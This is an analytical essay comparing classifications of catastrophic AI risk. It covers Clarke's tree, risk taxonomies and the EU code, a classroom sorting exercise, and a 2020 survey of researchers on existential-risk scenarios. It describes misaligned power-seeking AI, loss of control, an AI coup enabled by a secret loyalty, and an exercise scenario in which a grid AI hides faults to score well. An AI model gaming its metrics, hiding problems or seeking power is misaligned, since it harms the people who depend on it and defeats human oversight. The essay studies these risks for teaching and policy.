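The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions use these headings, which are close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's misuse, accident and structure. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction.

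The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sorts risks by type of danger instead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the code's four "systemic risks" as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The international report uses "systemic" differently, so an AI-designed pathogen is a systemic risk in the European code but falls under malicious use in the report. Stable totalitarianism and value erosion aren't on the European list.

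Scholars can compare many schemes using the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from existing documents. It records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reported that it held over 1,600 risks in September 2025 and that many fit no single category cleanly. That figure counts entries, so a danger that appears in several documents may be counted more than once. Value erosion is hard to classify by the repository's criteria because it is unclear who causes it or whether anyone intends it.

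Grey and Segerie's own scheme, written as a textbook chapter, classifies risks by cause and by severity. The causes are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and severity ranges from individual harm to existential catastrophe. They list races, accidents, corporate indifference, coordination failures and unpredictability separately, as "risk amplifiers".

### Three scenarios in five classifications

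The table classifies an AI-assisted pandemic, an AI-enabled coup and a gradual loss of human influence. The pandemic is assumed to kill everyone, and the coup is assumed to lead to permanent world rule.

| Classification | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-enabled coup | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Other sources: engineered pathogens | Other sources: stable totalitarianism | Other sources: value erosion |
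| Critch and Russell | Criminal or state weaponisation | Criminal or state weaponisation | Nobody in particular responsible |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misuse, unless the developer leads it | Structural risks |
| Dafoe | No clear place | Authoritarianism, or control and political order | Value erosion from competition |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use | AI race |

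Clarke puts all three scenarios in one branch, while the other classifications separate the gradual loss of influence from the coup. Clarke's lower-level entries distinguish them, so a translation of his scheme needs those entries as well as the four branches.

DeepMind's scheme has no category for the coup. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by what the developer intended. If the head of an AI company builds a secret loyalty into its systems and uses them to seize power, neither the user nor the systems are acting against the developer's intent. The coup isn't a mistake or a structural risk either, because one person could have prevented it by deciding differently. This gap matters more than an ordinary one would, because a company is poorly placed to guard against its own leadership.

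For the pandemic, Critch and Russell's distinction between criminals and states has practical consequences. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with openly released AI models. Releasing a powerful model looks reckless if terrorists are the main threat, but if the threat is a state that will have such models anyway, a release might help defenders more than the state. Clarke's classification uses the same entry for pathogens in both cases.

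### Final causes or responsible people

Clarke's scheme is better than most for checking whether a list of dangers omits a kind of existential catastrophe. DeepMind's four areas would give a reader little reason to think of a stable dictatorship, or of a comfortable world stuck with badly chosen values. The advantage over the broader academic schemes is smaller, because Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and Grey and Segerie discuss the lock-in of values at some length.

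Clarke's classification has only a partial advantage on s-risks. It gives them a whole branch, but that branch covers only threats and conflict. Grey and Segerie treat astronomical suffering as a level of severity, so they can include digital minds that people exploit for labour or create carelessly in simulations. Those cases involve no threats, so they have no obvious place in Clarke's tree.

Separating final causes from contributing ones is a more distinctive strength. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' headings, a race that pushes a company into releasing a rogue AI belongs in two categories at once. That does no harm in a survey, but it would spoil any attempt to add up the risks. The drawback is that final causes draw attention to the last step before a catastrophe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same complaint about the categories of accident and misuse, arguing that people who look only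 at the last step tend to regulate only that step. Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute compares risk factors to smoking, since persuading people not to smoke can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy.

The rival schemes are more useful for deciding who should do what. They can also show when fixing one problem makes another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably serves its users also serves the malicious ones. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. The trade-off is easy to see in a scheme that lists misalignment and misuse side by side, but harder to see in Clarke's tree, where the reduced misalignment risk appears in one branch and the added misuse risk is spread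 over the others.

Clarke's classification has no category for AI races and careless organisations, but this is its easiest fault to fix. Both are risk factors in Clarke's sense, so they could join conflict and bad public reasoning in his third branch. Grey and Segerie's amplifiers are already close to that expanded branch.

Even with these additions, the classification wouldn't show who has to act, so each scenario needs a second label naming the responsible party. A coup led by a president and one led by the head of an AI company would both remain under stable totalitarianism, but the second label would direct attention to military command for the president and to the company's control over its own models for the company head.

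## Using it to teach and to set priorities

Since 2022 several people have recommended or cited Clarke's classification, but no known syllabus assigns it, and its traceable link to courses is indirect.

### Citations and courses

The warmest recommendation of Clarke's post came ten months later in *A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023), written by a research assistant who had been learning the field for nine months. The summary highly recommends the post and a research agenda by Dafoe as overviews of threat models (accounts of how a catastrophe could come about). But the five threat models it describes don't follow Clarke's branches. It separates takeover by an AI agent from gradual loss of control through automation, treats misinformation as a route to totalitarianism and pathogens as weapons in a great-power war, and leaves out the "lame" future.

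The summary also links the classification to courses. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety, and a participant's reading list for its governance course, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), includes the summary in week 9, in an extra track on building up the field. The list also includes Clarke's posts on the AI governance landscape, in week 9, and on the field's talent needs, in week 8. The course didn't assign the classification itself, but students could have found it by following the summary's recommendation.

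For its week on catastrophic risks, BlueDot Impact wrote its own overview of how AI could worsen older dangers. The overview covers bioterrorism, disinformation, concentrated power, war and failures of coordination, much like Clarke's two middle branches, and calls disinformation a "risk factor". But it credits Dafoe, as well as Hendrycks and colleagues, and doesn't mention Clarke. He too drew on Dafoe, so the resemblance probably comes from a shared source. The course also used Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika's summary of their four categories of risk.

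Earlier courses are harder to check. The organiser of one removed the outdated curriculum from its announcement, *AI Governance Course*. An early syllabus from CUEA, the effective altruism group at Columbia University, requires Clarke's 2020 post about Christiano's scenario, not "Classifying sources of AI x-risk".

More recent courses use other material. MAIA, a student group at MIT, assigns Hendrycks and colleagues as core reading for the week on threat models in its *AI Safety Fundamentals* curriculum (2026). BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, does the same in its policy fellowship. At Stanford, Stamos's *AI Safety Part I* has a list of leading risk taxonomies that starts with the MIT repository. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, on "pathways to harm", teaches mainly through particular scenarios, including the coups in Forethought's report.

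Clarke's post may have lost out to the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues because it is short and covers only existential risk. Their long paper includes stories and historical cases, and a teacher can assign it in pieces. Stamos's students also need to classify deepfake fraud and a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, and neither belongs in Clarke's tree.

Researchers have cited the post without building much on it. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists it among ten overviews and taxonomies of AI risk. The review puts all ten under direct threats, though Clarke's third branch would fit better under its separate heading for AI's indirect contributions to risk factors. Arda reprinted Clarke's tree but then proposed twelve political risks, most of them immediate, and left existential risk to others. *My model of how different AI risks fit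 together* (Clare, 2024) sorts risks by stage of development. One commenter on it pointed readers to Clarke's classification, and another asked how Clare's related to the alternatives.

### A sorting exercise

A teacher could still get a useful hour out of the tree. Everyone reads the same short scenarios and sorts them alone, writing down a branch, a reason, and one fact that would change their mind. They compare answers only afterwards, because people who hear a confident answer first tend to adopt it. These three scenarios should produce some disagreement:

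- A power company hands its network to an AI system that scores well when it reports few faults. The system learns to hide faults, and a blackout of several months kills two million people. The country rebuilds.
- After a long consultation, a world parliament adopts a constitution that AI systems will enforce for ever. Most people like it. Nobody can amend it.
- Two states let AI systems negotiate for them in a nuclear standoff. Each system has reason to exaggerate its side's resolve, neither can prove that it is telling the truth, and the talks fail. Civilisation never recovers from the war.

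The blackout is at most a risk factor, because the system never gains lasting control and the country recovers. Many students will still put it under misaligned AI because the system has the wrong goal.

The constitution is meant as an example of a "lame" future. Students who approve of it may deny that anything has gone wrong, and they can't use the tree to check whether they're right, because that depends on how much better the future could have been.

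The standoff is adapted from an overview in which BlueDot Impact points out that even perfectly skilled negotiators can fail when they have reasons to lie or can't bind themselves to a deal. It belongs under other sources, with nuclear war, because Clarke's fourth branch is about astronomical suffering. A student working from Arda's description could easily misplace it, since Arda shortens the fourth branch's name to "Conflict between powerful AI systems".

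A simple measure of agreement is the share of pairs of students who chose the same category. Suppose twelve students sort the blackout, and seven choose misaligned AI, four choose risk factors and one chooses other sources. Twelve students make 66 pairs. The seven make 21 pairs who agree and the four make 6, so 27 of the 66 pairs agree, or 41%. The class can start with the scenario that scores lowest. A high score doesn't mean the answer is right, because a whole class with Arda's label in front of it might agree on the wrong category for the standoff.

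The facts students wrote down help to explain their disagreements. If a student would move the story to another branch on learning that the blackout system had also permanently locked out its operators, the story needs another sentence, and everyone can sort it again. If no fact would change either side's mind, they disagree about the categories, as Clarke and Mauricio did in their exchange about dangerous technology.

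Students could also apply the tree to published writing. Open Casebook's *Threat 2*, part of a law casebook, includes a similar exercise in which students judge whether an author writing about AI disinformation has characterised the type of risk accurately and comprehensively. With Clarke's tree, students could mark where an article moves from a risk factor to a final catastrophe without explaining the steps between.

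### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, two years before the post, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, which catastrophes they thought most likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reported the answers of the 75 who replied (56%).

Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. In one from 2012–2014, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the likelihood at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. Clarke and his co-authors instead asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of five scenarios was, with an "other" option for everything else. The right-hand column below shows where the scenarios fit in the later tree.

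| Survey scenario | What happens | Place in Clarke's tree |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misaligned power-seeking AI |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Misaligned power-seeking AI |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence | Misaligned power-seeking AI |
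| War | People fight a war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI | Other sources |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Mostly other sources |
| Other | Anything else | Any branch |

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The medians add up to less than 100% because each may come from a different person.

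The medians were similar, but the researchers disagreed a lot. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance of answers from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 if the researchers had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer.

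The respondents also weren't confident in their answers. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on fair dice).

Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should explore the scenarios in more detail, particularly the neglected ones. "Superintelligence" had received far more attention than the other scenarios, though its estimate was no higher, and most of the scenarios people described under "other" had no public write-up.

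The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers gave them more than two years before ChatGPT, and five years before the papers on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. Nearly all the respondents already worked on AI risk, so the survey shows how that community divided its worries, but not whether outsiders would share them. When *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, someone replying for the team called the results only "signposts" and admitted that the scenarios overlapped somewhat.

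The answers also can't be converted into estimates for Clarke's four branches. Three of the five scenarios belong to his first branch, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. Respondents could include value erosion, the "lame" future and s-risks only under "other", which doesn't separate them from further kinds of misalignment. Risk factors have no share because respondents were asked which catastrophe happened, not what made it more likely.

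### From estimates to priorities

In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riche, tried to use the survey to set priorities anyway. He matched each scenario to a field of work that would make it less likely, and found that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment. He wondered whether the main fields were all within a factor of ten of each other.

Clarke doubted that people could use the survey to set priorities among fields, because the respondents were very unsure, the scenarios overlapped, and fields don't correspond one-to-one to scenarios. He thought, for example, that some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He recommended comparing specific plans instead of whole fields.

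Riche replied that uncertainty is itself a reason to spread effort across several risks, that the overlap between the misalignment scenarios and the other two didn't look large, and that broad comparisons take much less work. He has a point about the early stages. A funder with no other information should probably not put everything into one branch when researchers disagree this much.

The size of a branch is a poor guide to where the next pound would do the most good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that misaligned AI accounts for 50% of the total risk and engineered pathogens for 9%. A new training method that removes a fiftieth of the misalignment risk cuts the total by 1%. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA that removes a third of the pathogen risk cuts it by 3%. If both cost the same, the screening is the better buy, even though its branch is much smaller.

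Clarke's point about cooperation matters here too. Suppose war accounts for 10% of the risk and misalignment for 50%. An agreement between states that cuts the war risk by a tenth and the misalignment risk by a fiftieth would cut the total risk by 2%. Someone who assessed the agreement only as a measure against war would count only half of that reduction. We can add the two effects as long as we count each catastrophe only once.

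### Governance measures for each branch

The tree can also show which dangers existing rules leave out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is easy to compare with the tree because three of the four risks it lists correspond to parts of Clarke's first three branches.

For misaligned AI, the relevant item is loss of control. Companies' safety frameworks also generally include tests for dangerous capabilities, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts advanced autonomous behaviour among the threats it covers. Tests only help if somebody acts on the results, and BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, a unit of its current governance course, warns students that legal authority to act is different from having the people, access and technical capacity. The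 unit starts with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two analysts found it "unclear" whether any existing law required anyone to report the incident.

In the second branch, the code covers engineered pathogens under its item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Arda thought the EU's AI Act itself was weak here because of its exceptions for open-source models and its high threshold for treating a model as a systemic risk. The code's list doesn't include the dystopias, and measures against other branches could make one of them more likely. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* teaches students that stronger institutions and universal monitoring are a natural response to fast AI progress but could also lead to lock-in and abuse. BlueDot Impact's *Exercise* on governing under acceleration lists constitutional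 limits on government control of AI as one possible approach, but this is a proposed safeguard, not a rule in force.

Only half of the risk factors branch has a counterpart in the code. The item on harmful manipulation covers some damage to public reasoning, but probably not the splintering that Clarke thought could happen without bad intentions. European law does little to address the other half, conflict, because the AI Act excludes systems designed exclusively for military purposes. Limits on those systems would have to come from elsewhere, such as the international ban on autonomous weapons that campaigners have sought for years.

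No current governance measure seems to be aimed at s-risks from conflict between AI systems. The 2023 summary of AI governance found little public writing on such conflict, let alone policy. BlueDot Impact's overview mentions two partial remedies for failed bargaining: ways for AI systems to verify each other's private information, and ways to commit to a deal. But verification can expose a side's weaknesses, and the ability to commit also lets a system make binding threats, which is the danger Clarke's fourth branch describes.
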